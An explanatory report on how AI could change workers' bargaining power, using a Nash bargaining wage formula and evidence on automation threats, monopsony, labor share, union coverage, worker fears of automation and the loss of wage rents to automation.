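# Artificial Intelligence and the Bargaining Power of Workers: How AI Could Shift It, and Proposals to Strengthen It

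## What bargaining power is and how it is measured

Bargaining power is a party's ability to obtain a larger share of what an employment relationship produces, or better terms within it. Pay is the usual measure, but hours, job security and control over how the work is done also count. Economists have long attributed changes in bargaining power to unemployment, unions, labor law and foreign competition. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer influence. Software that can do part of a job changes how much an employer can do without the worker, but it also changes how much the worker can produce in a day and, perhaps, how easily the worker can find a better job. These effects do not all change bargaining power in the same direction, and "workers are losing bargaining power" can mean several things, some of which leave wages higher than before. A simple account of how a single wage is set helps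 to distinguish these meanings.

### One job and its wage

Suppose a worker and an employer can together produce output worth y a day. If they fail to agree, the worker falls back on another job or on unemployment benefit, worth b, and the employer falls back on an empty position or another candidate, worth v. Economists call these fallbacks outside options. The surplus is y − b − v, which is what the two produce together beyond what they could get apart.

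A surplus exists because finding a match takes money and effort. Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, in the San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), point out that firms pay for vacancies and interviews, while job seekers work through advertisements and applications. Once a firm and a worker have met, both would rather settle than start again, so there is a range of wages that both would accept. If b is 50 and v is 0, any wage between 50 and 100 leaves both better off than parting.

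The standard way to pick one wage from that range is the Nash bargain, after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the wage w that maximizes (w − b)^β × (y − w − v)^(1−β), the product of the two parties' gains, with a weight β between 0 and 1 on the worker's gain. At the maximum, β(y − w − v) = (1 − β)(w − b), and solving for w gives

w = b + β(y − b − v).

The worker gets the equivalent of the outside option plus a share β of the surplus. With y = 100, b = 50, v = 0 and β = ½, the wage is 50 + ½ × 50 = 75, and the employer keeps 25. The worker rent is the 25 by which the wage exceeds the outside option. The results below come from changing one number at a time.

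| Case | Surplus | Wage | Worker rent | Wage as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| β falls to 0.4 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 70% |
| b rises to 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| y rises to 120 | 70 | 85 | 35 | 71% |

People use "bargaining power" to mean the worker's share of the surplus (β), the outside options, or the size of the surplus. A fall in β moves 5 from the worker to the employer and leaves the surplus unchanged. A better outside option for the worker raises the wage but shrinks the worker's rent, which is how much better this job is than the alternative. Higher output raises the wage by 10 but lowers the worker's share of output, even though neither side has become a tougher bargainer. A rise in v, the employer's outside option, lowers the wage, and an option to automate affects the wage by raising v.

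The even split is a simplifying assumption. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) averaged studies of how pay changes when a particular firm becomes more productive, and found that workers receive about 10 cents of each extra dollar. That implies a β near 0.1, which would put the baseline wage at 55.

They then tested the role of b, the other half of the formula. Austria raised unemployment benefits in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001 for workers in some pay bands but not others, and the team compared wage growth in the two groups. Austrian workers who quit can claim benefits after 28 days, so the benefit is a real fallback in wage negotiations. With β at 0.1, the formula implies that an extra dollar of benefits should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. Wages rose by less than one cent, and the data rule out an increase above three cents. The result held for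 low-paid workers and for people hired straight out of unemployment.

This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of the formula, in which unemployment is the alternative that sets pay, but less of a problem for the broader idea that outside options matter. In some models the relevant alternative is a competing job offer. In others the threat is to prolong the talks, and an outside offer matters only if it is good enough to take. If neither side earns anything during a stalemate and they would otherwise split 100 evenly, an outside offer of 40 to the worker changes nothing, while an offer of 60 raises the wage to 60. If real negotiations work this way, small improvements in either side's alternative may have no effect until it becomes good enough to take, and then matter a great deal.

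### Rents, monopsony, and power beyond the single job

A hotel cook who earns $24 an hour, and could get $20 in any other kitchen in town, has a worker rent of $4 an hour. The cook would lose that $4 if dismissed, and the employer could try to take some of it back without the cook quitting.

Monopsony power is an employer's ability to pay less than a worker's output is worth without losing many workers. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* frames this as how many workers would quit within a year of a 5 percent pay cut. In a perfectly competitive labor market, nearly all of them would. A nurse with a child in the local school and only one other hospital within driving distance would probably stay. The textbook cause of monopsony power is a shortage of employers, but workers' lack of information can also create it. Jayakumar (2025), in *Firms'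 Wage-Setting Power*, describes a Dallas Fed model in which employers gain power over pay simply because workers find it costly to learn which jobs would suit them. In the formula, such a worker has a low b, and β is also close to zero where the employer posts a wage and refuses to negotiate.

Collective power comes from acting together. A city can replace one striking bus driver by the next morning, but if every driver strikes, no buses run. The strike pushes the employer's fallback below zero, because rent and loan payments are still due but no revenue comes in. If the strike costs the employer 20 per worker, v is −20 and the baseline wage becomes 50 + ½ × 70 = 85. Political power works through the state. If a legislature raises the minimum wage to $15, a dishwasher earning $13 gets a raise without negotiating, because the law has ruled out the lower part of the bargaining range.

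Stansbury and Summers (2020) treat worker power as separate from both monopsony power and monopoly power (a firm's power over its customers). They argue that a decline in worker power can explain high corporate profits and a falling labor share as well as a rise in monopoly power can, and that the direct evidence for it is better. In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, they attribute the decline to shrinking private-sector unions, a minimum wage that lost real value, shareholder activism and harsher management. Most of these causes involve collective and political power, which a formula for one job takes as given.

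### What the common measures capture

Researchers have to infer bargaining power from indicators that also move with other things, because no statistical office publishes β and nobody observes b or v directly.

Labor share is the fraction of national or company income that goes to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 53.0 percent of US business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Leduc and Liu put it at about 63 percent in 2000 and 56 percent in 2018. The drop is too large to be explained away by measurement problems, though it is unclear how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay, and revisions can be larger than the change in a quarter. In August the agency had put the second quarter at 52.9 percent, as GDN Online reported, and the autumn revision must have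 raised that figure for 53.0 to be a record low.

Labor share is also hard to interpret, because it measures how income is divided and can fall while workers grow richer, as in the last row of the table above. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same possibility for a whole economy. The outcome there depends on how easily AI replaces labor, expressed as an elasticity σ (higher means easier). Labor's share falls whenever σ exceeds 1, but the wage falls only when σ exceeds about 3. Between those values, AI raises total income and the wage but lowers labor's share. A record-low labor share is therefore weak evidence about β by itself. GDN Online attributes the long decline to several causes, including weaker unions and globalization.

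Comparing growth in pay with growth in productivity is close to the same measure. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour rose 2.1 percent and hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0 percent. Some of a gap like that can come from prices, because the agency adjusts pay for the prices of what consumers buy and output for the prices of what businesses sell. Average pay also doesn't show who received the raise. It goes up if a company doubles its executives' bonuses, even when the warehouse staff gain nothing.

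Wage markdowns are the measure closest to the formula, since they compare a worker's pay with what that worker adds to the firm's revenue. The baseline job, with output of 100 and a wage of 75, has a markdown ratio of 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that workers receive all the revenue they add. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimated an average ratio of 1.53 for US factories, or 65 cents of pay for each dollar that the last worker brings in. In the studies reviewed in *Monopsony power in the labor market*, removing employers' monopsony power would typically raise wages by 15 to 50 percent.

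Output per worker at the margin is itself an estimate, however, and the results depend heavily on the method. Yeh and colleagues find that the overall markdown in manufacturing shrank from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has grown sharply since. Kirov and Traina (2023), in *Labor Market Power and Technological Change in US Manufacturing*, find that it rose from 1 in 1972 to 2 in 2014. The two studies cover the same sector but disagree about whether the markdown grew or shrank over two decades. Kline (2025), in *Labor Market Monopsony*, adds that estimates of this kind often imply profit margins too large to believe, which is a reason for some caution about their levels. Kirov and Traina's explanation is still relevant to AI. They find that the markdown widened because the value of workers' output grew faster while wages kept growing at the same pace, and that it widened most in plants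 that used more information technology.

Union coverage counts the workers who have an organization to bargain for them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 percent of US employees belonged to a union in 2025, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. Unions represented 11.2 percent, including nonmembers covered by a contract. Private-sector membership was 5.9 percent. Coverage does not show whether a union has ever gone on strike or could win one. The pay gap is also an imperfect measure of bargaining power. Full-time union members earned a median of $1,404 a week, compared with $1,174 for nonunion workers, but the agency cautions that occupation, age, region and firm size account for part of the difference. The industry figures are the most relevant to AI. Membership was 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical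 services, so unions are nearly absent from much of the office work that current AI systems do best.

Quit and job-change rates come closest to measuring b. People mostly quit when they have something better or expect to find it, and an employer who knows this has to pay more to keep them. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that 2.1 percent of US employees quit in October 2026, slightly fewer than in September. There were 3.1 million quits in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), compared with 4.3 million in September 2021 in FRED's *Quits* series.

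Low quits can mean that workers are content or that they are stuck. The hiring rate suggests they are stuck. Marketplace's *Quits ticked up, but economists say it's still a terrible time* (2026) put it at about its level in 2012 and 2013, when the United States was still recovering from the financial crisis. Yet layoffs were close to historic lows in October, and openings were at their highest since May 2024. Much of the increase in openings came from finance and professional services, two fields that Irwin counts among those most vulnerable to AI. The separation elasticity, which measures how strongly departures fall when an employer's wage rises, is a sharper indicator. A value near zero means that pay has little effect on whether workers leave, which gives the employer more power over pay. Estimating it requires matched data on wages and departures, and no official monthly series reports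 it.

### Where AI could enter the formula

AI's most discussed effect is on v, the employer's alternative to hiring. If software can do the job, that alternative improves and the wage falls, even if no job is automated. But in Leduc and Liu's model, the option to automate also encourages firms to create positions, because a machine can fill the post if the search for a worker fails. More openings improve workers' outside options, b, so workers may regain some of what they lose through v.

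AI can raise y by helping people produce more, and the formula gives workers a share β of the gain. The size of β matters more here than anywhere else. Apart from bargaining, the effect on pay depends heavily on whether AI replaces a worker's skill or makes it more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a competitive economy in which the pay of workers who complement AI rises with total output. During the transition, the pay of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI, so it falls if that price falls, however productive they are.

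AI could strengthen or weaken a worker's outside option. An AI system that can do an accountant's work for one firm can do it for others, so the accountant's fallback jobs may all lose value at once. But AI that helps people find and compare vacancies would reduce the information costs in the Dallas Fed model, and capable software might let workers threaten more credibly to leave for self-employment.

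Closer supervision could reduce both rents and β. Answering questions about their paper, Stansbury and Summers accept that employee-monitoring technology could have helped erode worker rents, since managers who see more can push pay nearer to the least a company can get away with. Collective power would weaken if software kept a service running through a strike, and workers' political influence could weaken if governments and firms came to depend less on their labor. Workers with scarce roles in building or running AI systems would gain bargaining power.

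The formula leaves out one effect, which occurs across firms rather than within a single job. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers with AI also removes some of the spending that other firms rely on, and it bears only a small part of the damage. Even a fair bargain between a worker and an employer could leave the loss to other firms unchanged, because the people who suffer it work for or own those firms.

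## How the option to automate weakens workers in wage negotiations

The automation option is the profit an employer could make by having a machine or AI system do the job. It enters the wage formula through v, so it can lower pay even if the employer never automates the job.

### A machine in the wage formula

The baseline job has y = 100, b = 50, β = ½ and a wage of 75. Suppose a vendor starts selling software that can produce the same 100 a day and costs 70 a day to license, run and check. The employer could now earn 30 a day without the worker, so v = 30. The surplus shrinks from 50 to 20, and the wage becomes 50 + ½ × 20 = 60. The worker loses 15 a day and the employer gains it, even though the worker does the same work and the employer has not bought the software.

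If the software's cost drops to 50 a day, v reaches 50 and no surplus remains. The worker won't accept less than 50 and the employer can make 50 without the worker, so the job goes to the software. By then the wage has already fallen to the worker's fallback, declining gradually as the software got cheaper. Anyone who looks for the effect of AI only at firms that have installed it will miss this pay cut.

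The same AI may also help the worker produce more. If output rises to 130 while v stays at 30, the surplus returns to 50 and the wage to 75. The worker is then 30 percent more productive but earns the same as before AI arrived, and the employer gets all of the extra 30.

| Case | y | v | Surplus | Wage | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| AI could do the job | 100 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
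| The same AI gets cheaper | 100 | 50 | 0 | none, job automated | 50 |
| AI could do the job and also helps the worker | 130 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| AI only helps the worker | 130 | 0 | 80 | 90 | 40 |

With b fixed, the change in the wage equals β times the change in y minus the change in v, so pay rises only if AI adds more to y than to v. Central bankers make a similar distinction between AI that makes workers more productive and AI that makes capital more productive. In a July 2026 speech, an official at the ECB, the euro area's central bank, said that AI that makes workers more productive raises their incomes by an amount that depends partly on their bargaining power. In the formula, one product can raise both y and v, and the change in pay then depends on the difference between the two increases.

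How much a worker loses to the threat of automation depends on β. With β near 0.1, the estimate from Jäger and colleagues, an automation option of 30 lowers the baseline wage only from 55 to 52, because the worker had little rent to lose. The threat lowers wages most in jobs where workers had secured a large share of the surplus. For a worker with a low β, the bigger danger is that AI lowers b, because a drop of 10 in b lowers the wage by 9.

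If the real threat in wage talks is delay, the option to automate lowers the wage only when it is worth more to the employer than the deal they would otherwise reach with the worker. If the two would split 100 evenly and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, software worth 30 to the employer leaves the wage at 50, while software worth 60 pushes it down to 40. On this view, pay holds steady as the software improves, then falls quickly once replacing the worker would be more profitable than keeping them on the old terms. Evidence on whether pay erodes gradually would help decide between the two theories, but it is hard to collect because nobody records the threats made in wage talks.

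### Leduc and Liu's model

Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built the automation option into a model of the whole US economy to see how much it matters over the business cycle. In their model, a firm with an open position begins each quarter by drawing a random one-time cost of automating it. The firm automates if that cost is less than the difference between what the position would be worth with a machine in it and what it is worth as a vacancy. The position then leaves the labor market for good. Otherwise, the firm advertises for a worker and finds one within the quarter 71 percent of the time. If it fails to hire, it draws a new cost the next quarter and chooses again.

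In the standard model of job search, firms keep opening positions until one more is worth nothing, so a firm that fails to agree with a worker is left with a position of no value. In Leduc and Liu's model, positions are costly to create, so an open one is worth something, and the chance of automating it later makes it worth more. The firm and the worker split the surplus from a hire equally, but the option to automate means the firm loses less if the worker turns down its offer, which lets it negotiate a lower wage. The model's estimated chance of automating an open position is 9.6 percent a quarter.

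The paper supports the figure by comparing it with Census survey data, in which 30.4 percent of US workers were at firms that used advanced technology to automate tasks. The comparison is loose, because working at a firm that has automated something is different from holding a job that has a 38 percent yearly chance of automation if it falls vacant. The 38 percent figure looks high.

In the model, the option to automate offsets part of the bargaining power that workers gain in a boom, when jobs are plentiful and staff are hard to replace. Each unit of output is worth more in a boom, so a machine that can produce it is worth more too. At first the value of a machine rises faster than the value of a vacancy, so firms automate at costs they would previously have rejected, and the probability of automation goes up. After a general rise in productivity, this effect lasts about six quarters, until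 the rising value of vacancies reverses it. During those quarters workers ask for more, but employers have a better alternative to paying it. Wages still rise, but by less than productivity. When a surge in demand causes the boom, real wages dip slightly at first.

The option to automate can raise or lower employment. Automating positions leaves fewer for job seekers to fill, but the option also leads firms to open more positions, which can more than make up for those lost. In the estimated model, a jump in machine productivity reduces unemployment, but wages rise by less than output per worker, so workers receive a smaller share of what they produce.

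Leduc and Liu fitted the model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. When they reran it without the automation threat, the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated 36 percent less, relative to the fluctuation in wages. The correlation between wage growth and productivity growth was 10 percent higher.

The paper's comparison case holds the probability of automation at its average level, so firms can still automate, but the chance no longer rises and falls with the economy. The 36 percent therefore measures how much a varying threat of automation adds to the ups and downs of the job market. The paper does not estimate how much lower pay is because employers could automate.

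The main version of the model allows firms to automate only vacancies. In one extension, firms can automate jobs that people already hold, and wages respond just as weakly. In another, machines replace less-skilled workers but need skilled workers to run them. The threat of automation then holds down pay for less-skilled workers and raises it for skilled workers. This threat weakens somewhat in a boom that makes skilled staff more expensive, because automation becomes more expensive too.

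### Evidence from falling computer prices

If the option to automate works as the model describes, a fall in the price of automation should bring more vacancies and lower unemployment in industries where machines can do more of the work. Wages could rise or fall, because better job prospects raise pay and the threat of automation lowers it.

Leduc and Liu used the price of computer equipment as a stand-in for the cost of automation. For the share of each industry's tasks that machines could do, they used McKinsey Global Institute scores, which run from about 0.3 in education and professional services to above 0.6 in manufacturing, transport and restaurants. Their data cover 15 US industries from 2001 to 2019, except for the wage data, which cover 12 industries and start in 1985. Their estimates imply that a 10 percent fall in computer prices raised vacancies about 1 percent more in an industry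 with a score of 0.6 than in one with a score of 0.3. Unemployment also fell more in the industry with the higher score.

Wages in the more exposed industries fell by a tiny amount in any one quarter. Wages change slowly, though, and the regression implies that the gap would grow to about 0.3 percent if the price drop persisted. Computer prices fell by far more than 10 percent over those decades, so the accumulated effect could be substantial. The wage result is also the least reliable of the set, statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Controlling for union membership tripled the estimate but increased its margin of error enough to include zero.

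The results are more persuasive together than individually. Exposed industries had more vacancies, less unemployment and slightly lower pay, which is what one would expect if cheap computers gave employers a better alternative in wage negotiations and employers created more jobs as a result. If computers had simply replaced workers, these industries should have had fewer vacancies and more unemployment. The results also held in regressions that left out the sectors most open to trade, where the real threat might have been moving production abroad. However, the data do not record wage negotiations, and some of the lower pay may come from machines that firms did install.

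All of this evidence concerns earlier automation through computers, industrial robots and conventional software, and it ends in 2019. The industry scores are also a poor guide to the present, since they put professional services near the bottom and language models now do much of what those firms sell. Whether generative AI has changed wages is a separate empirical question. The mechanism in Leduc and Liu carries over, and its strength depends on whether employers can plausibly replace workers with AI.

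### When the threat is credible

An automation option is worth what the employer expects to earn from it, allowing for the chance that it fails. Suppose the software in the earlier example earns 30 a day if it works and loses 20 a day if it doesn't, through lost customers and the cost of rehiring. If the employer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of working, the option is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, and the wage falls from 75 to 70. At a 40 percent chance, the option is worth nothing and the wage stays at 75.

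The threat to automate also depends on how soon the system would be ready. An employer who needs the phones answered on Monday can't use a system that will be ready next year as leverage. When Leduc and Liu changed their model so that machines take one quarter to become productive, the swings in the labor market were about 97 percent as large as without the delay. But three months is quick for a company that has to connect an AI system to its records, check its mistakes and retrain the remaining staff.

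Some employers have learned what their option to automate was worth by using it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, resumed hiring human customer service staff in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that it had relied too much on an AI chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years, after automated quality checks fell short. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford's chief executive put the savings on warranty and recall costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For those engineers, y was higher and v lower than Ford had believed.

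Nobody knows how common such reversals are. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, and 16 percent said that AI had replaced them and that the employer later asked them back. Among Americans the figure was 19 percent, which is the basis for the headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026). If that share held for all American workers, it would be tens of millions of people, while Bussewitz describes AI-related job cuts as affecting tens of thousands. Respondents may have counted a reassignment or a lost contract as replacement. Some surveys of employers covered by TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) found that about a third of firms that had tried to replace workers with AI either rehired some or regretted the decision, while the research firm Forrester put the share with regrets at 55 percent.

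In the SHL survey, 51 percent of workers invited back wanted a substantial raise, 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8 percent would not return at all. An employer who asks a former worker to return reveals that the machine was a worse fallback than it looked, which gives the worker a good moment to bargain. But workers may not get these terms. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester expects employers to reverse half of the layoffs they made for AI, but to do it offshore or at lower wages. In the formula, v is the employer's best alternative of any kind. If the software cannot replace a worker but helps a cheaper worker abroad do the job, v may stay high and the original worker gains little.

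Reversals are also weak evidence about the next round of talks. Klarna reversed course on a chatbot from an earlier generation of AI, and an employer bargaining now will judge v by current systems and by what it expects during the contract. When a company blames AI for job cuts, that doesn't establish that AI can do the work. Bussewitz notes that some of this year's cuts were meant to free up money for AI spending.

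The formula assumes that both sides know v, but in practice the employer usually knows much more about it. A company can see the vendor's price, the error rate in its own trial and the date the system might be ready, while a worker sees only a press release. If the option is really worth 10 but the worker believes it is worth 30, the worker may settle for 60 when 70 was available. Employers therefore have a reason to talk up their software, and union demands for information about planned systems could affect pay as well as job security.

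### AI in recent pay talks

Reported cases of employers telling workers "take this wage or we will automate" are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. The nearest thing to an official view comes from Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist. In an October 2026 speech in Dublin, reported in WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), he said that AI's potential to replace some workers could weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labor's share of income. Euro-area inflation was then about twice the bank's 2 percent target, and wages had not kept up. Lane also said that AI had not yet changed labor-market trends, and he attributed workers' difficulty in winning raises partly to low hiring. Low hiring works through b because it leaves workers with fewer other jobs to move to, and it would weaken them with or without AI.

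Unions in British Columbia report that employers refused to negotiate over AI in talks for longshore workers, health-care workers and teachers, according to Phan Nay's *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (2026). Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the provincial labor federation's AI committee, said employers argue that "no one knows what it is yet, and it's moving too fast." The employers may describe the talks differently. Public-sector unions in Ontario have also brought AI clauses into their talks, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of employer resistance.

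An employer's refusal to bargain over AI affects v much as a threat would. Under a contract that doesn't mention AI, the employer can automate if the technology works and ignore it if it doesn't. The uncertainty that employers cite is a reason for them to want that freedom, because an option is worth more when the outcome is hard to predict and the holder can decline to use it.

A clause that makes automation more expensive reduces that value. *The AI Layoff Trap* analyzes severance pay, where a payment for each task automated reduces the firm's saving, so firms automate less. In the baseline job, severance that costs the employer the equivalent of 20 a day would cut v from 30 to 10 and raise the wage from 60 to 70, or higher if the worker can count on receiving the money. The employer would pay the higher wage even if it never automated anything, which partly explains why employers resist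 clauses about machines they have no immediate plans to buy.

### What workers believe, and what they do about it

Even an unspoken threat of automation can lower pay if workers consider it when deciding how much to ask for. In March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Golin and Rauh surveyed 4,284 US workers aged 24 to 54 for *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2023). They asked how likely the workers were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35 percent. About 18 percent of workers saw no risk, and 38 percent put the chance above one half.

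Fear was greatest among people with the least education. Those who had not finished high school put their risk at 56 percent on average, compared with 32 percent for college graduates. Food preparation workers averaged 47 percent, and workers in community and social services just over 20 percent. Younger high earners were an exception to the pattern. Among the top tenth of earners, those under 40 put their risk at nearly 50 percent, while older people on similar pay put it below 30 percent.

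These beliefs are imprecise. When Golin and Rauh compared average beliefs in narrow occupations with those from a 2020 survey, the correlation was only 0.35. Small samples explain some of the mismatch, but it also suggests that people in the same line of work don't share a clear idea of what a machine could do to their job, which leaves room for an employer to influence what they believe.

Workers who saw no risk of losing their job to a machine favored an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing it favored a rate of about a third. More fearful workers were also more likely to say they would join a union, retrain or change occupation. They were more drawn to populist statements and more likely to say they would not vote. These correlations don't show that fear causes the attitudes, since someone who finds it hard to learn new skills might both fear automation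 and want a generous welfare state.

To isolate the effect of fear, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the sample a figure for the risk in their own occupation, taken from the average guess of workers in the 2020 survey. Some participants were told the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs, which made no significant difference. The figure was higher than their own estimate for about 55 percent and lower for most of the rest.

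Bad news increased support for redistribution. People who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average tax rate 4 percentage points higher. They also wanted a universal basic income (a payment to everyone, which would raise b) about twice as large, and were 9 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union or stay in one. Their plans to retrain or change occupation did not change. Good news had little effect on most answers, though people who received very good news became less supportive of government spending on retraining and the poor.

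A worker can improve b alone in two ways, by retraining or by changing occupation. Both are correlated with fear in the raw data, but the experiment suggests that fear doesn't cause them. Frightened workers instead turned toward a union or the government. If they acted on this, threatening to automate in order to hold down wages could make the workforce easier to organize.

Golin and Rauh's result may not carry over to real workplaces. They recorded intentions in a survey that took about 14 minutes, and saying yes to a union on a screen takes no effort, whereas joining one at a workplace without a union can mean months of effort and a conflict with management. They also did not ask whether people who expect a machine to replace them ask for less money, which is the question that matters most for the wage formula.

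## Which tasks AI takes over, and what that does to workers' leverage

Most automation takes over only part of a job, so economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which a person or a machine could do. An accounting clerk records transactions, reconciles bank statements, compiles tables and works out why an account won't balance. If software takes over the first three tasks, the clerk still has a job, but it now consists of working out why accounts won't balance.

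When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the effect on their bargaining power depends on whether those tasks paid more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and on how many other people can do the tasks that remain. Two workers can therefore lose the same share of their tasks, and one can gain bargaining power while the other loses it.

### Why employers automate well-paid tasks first

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms gain most from automating the tasks in which workers earn rents. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine could do an hour's work for $24. The employer saves $3 an hour by buying the machine, while the worker moves to the $20 job and loses $7. Society loses $4, because it spends $24 on machinery to free up an hour of labor that produces only $20 elsewhere.

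If the job had paid $20, the employer would have kept the worker. The $7 of rent makes buying the machine profitable, and how much society loses or gains depends on the machine's price.

| Machine's cost per hour | Employer's choice | Employer | Worker | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | keeps the worker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $24 | automates | +$3 | −$7 | −$4 |
| $20 | automates | +$7 | −$7 | 0 |
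| $16 | automates | +$11 | −$7 | +$4 |

Automation is wasteful here only when the machine costs between $20 and $27. If the machine costs less than $20, automation makes society richer, though the worker still loses $7.

In the model, rents can come from a union contract, a licensing rule, a social norm about fair pay, or an employer that pays extra because it can't watch its staff closely. High pay for a rare skill and extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work are not rents in this sense. A machine that takes over a dangerous job spares someone the danger, so society gains along with the firm.

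When a new technology could do many tasks equally well, firms automate the ones with the largest rents, because those save them the most. Workers who lose these tasks then compete for jobs that pay smaller rents or none. Their pay falls both because there is less demand for their labor and because the best jobs open to people like them are the first to go.

The worker in the example could offer to take a pay cut. Because the machine costs $24 an hour, keeping the worker creates a surplus of $4 an hour, and an even split would set the wage at $22. The employer would then save $5 instead of the $3 saved by automating, the worker would lose $5 instead of $7, and society would lose nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that rents are fixed, which rules out this deal, but their argument requires only that pay doesn't adjust fully. Incomplete adjustment is plausible where a national contract sets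 the wage, or where the employer fears that a pay cut would reduce effort. The option to automate therefore tends to lower pay where wages are flexible and to eliminate jobs where they are rigid.

### How much rent US workers lost

To measure these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the US. They estimated what share of each group's tasks automation had taken between 1980 and 2016. To do this, they calculated how much of the fall in labor's share of income in each of 49 industries could be explained by robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. They then assigned each industry's losses to groups according to how much of its routine work each group did. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate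 degrees lost few. If a group lost 10 percentage points more of its tasks than another group, its pay fell by about 20 percent relative to that group's.

They separated lost rents from the general fall in demand in two ways. The first compares workers within a group. The lowest-paid members earn little or no rent, so their losses measure the fall in the group's market wage. For each 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, pay fell by about 16 percent in the lower part of its pay range and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The larger fall near the top is consistent with machines having taken the group's better jobs.

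The other method estimates the rent in each type of job directly and tracks how workers moved between jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated rents from pay gaps between industries and occupations, the pay that people lost after a layoff, and how often people quit. Quit rates help separate rents from extra pay for bad conditions, because people rarely quit a job that pays rents but have no special reason to stay in one that pays more because it is unpleasant. On every measure, the groups most exposed to automation moved away from high-rent jobs. The automated jobs paid an estimated 19 to 45 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with a central estimate of 35 percent, which is the gap between $20 and $27 in the example.

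Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups of workers since 1980. Lower demand for labor accounts for 42 of the 52 points and lost rents for the other 10. Automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 percent over the period, but would have raised it by about 4.5 percent without the loss of rents. It lowered the pay of men without a college degree by 8 percent, compared with 2.4 percent if rents had not been lost.

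They also estimate that lost rents offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation. The example roughly reproduces these figures. They assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, which would save the employer $8.10 an hour on the $27 job. The worker loses $7 of rent, or 86 percent of the saving. If the rent were 20 percent, the job would pay $24, the employer would save $7.20, and the worker would lose $4, or 56 percent of the saving. The full model, which includes effects on other groups and industries, gives 90 and 60 percent respectively.

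The productivity result is therefore sensitive to the assumed cost saving, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take from industrial robots in factories and apply to every industry. An AI system that cut the cost of the $27 job by 60 percent would save $16.20, and the same $7 loss would offset only 43 percent of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume that machines took over only routine tasks, which fits 1980 to 2016 reasonably well but fits language models poorly. If AI can do the work of licensed professionals, whose pay may include rents from licensing, employers have a strong incentive to use it there unless licensing rules forbid it.

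### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Automation can also make the remaining workers harder to replace. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. If software takes over the simple tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on work that few others can do, but if it takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job.

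Accounting clerks are an example of the first outcome. Computers took over much of their basic bookkeeping and left them with problem-solving that requires training. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The opposite happened to inventory clerks. Software took over their expert tasks, such as flagging items priced below a government support level, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing. Over the same period their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

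An accounting clerk is now harder to replace, which lowers v in the wage formula, and can offer other firms a scarcer skill, which raises b. An experienced inventory clerk loses leverage because almost anyone who applies can now compete for the job. But b may rise for people who could not have done the old inventory job and now can.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They scored expertise by vocabulary, assuming that a description uses a rare, specialized word such as "conduit" only when the task calls for it. An increase of one standard deviation in the expertise of an occupation's tasks went with about 18 percent higher pay, while an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent lower employment over a decade.

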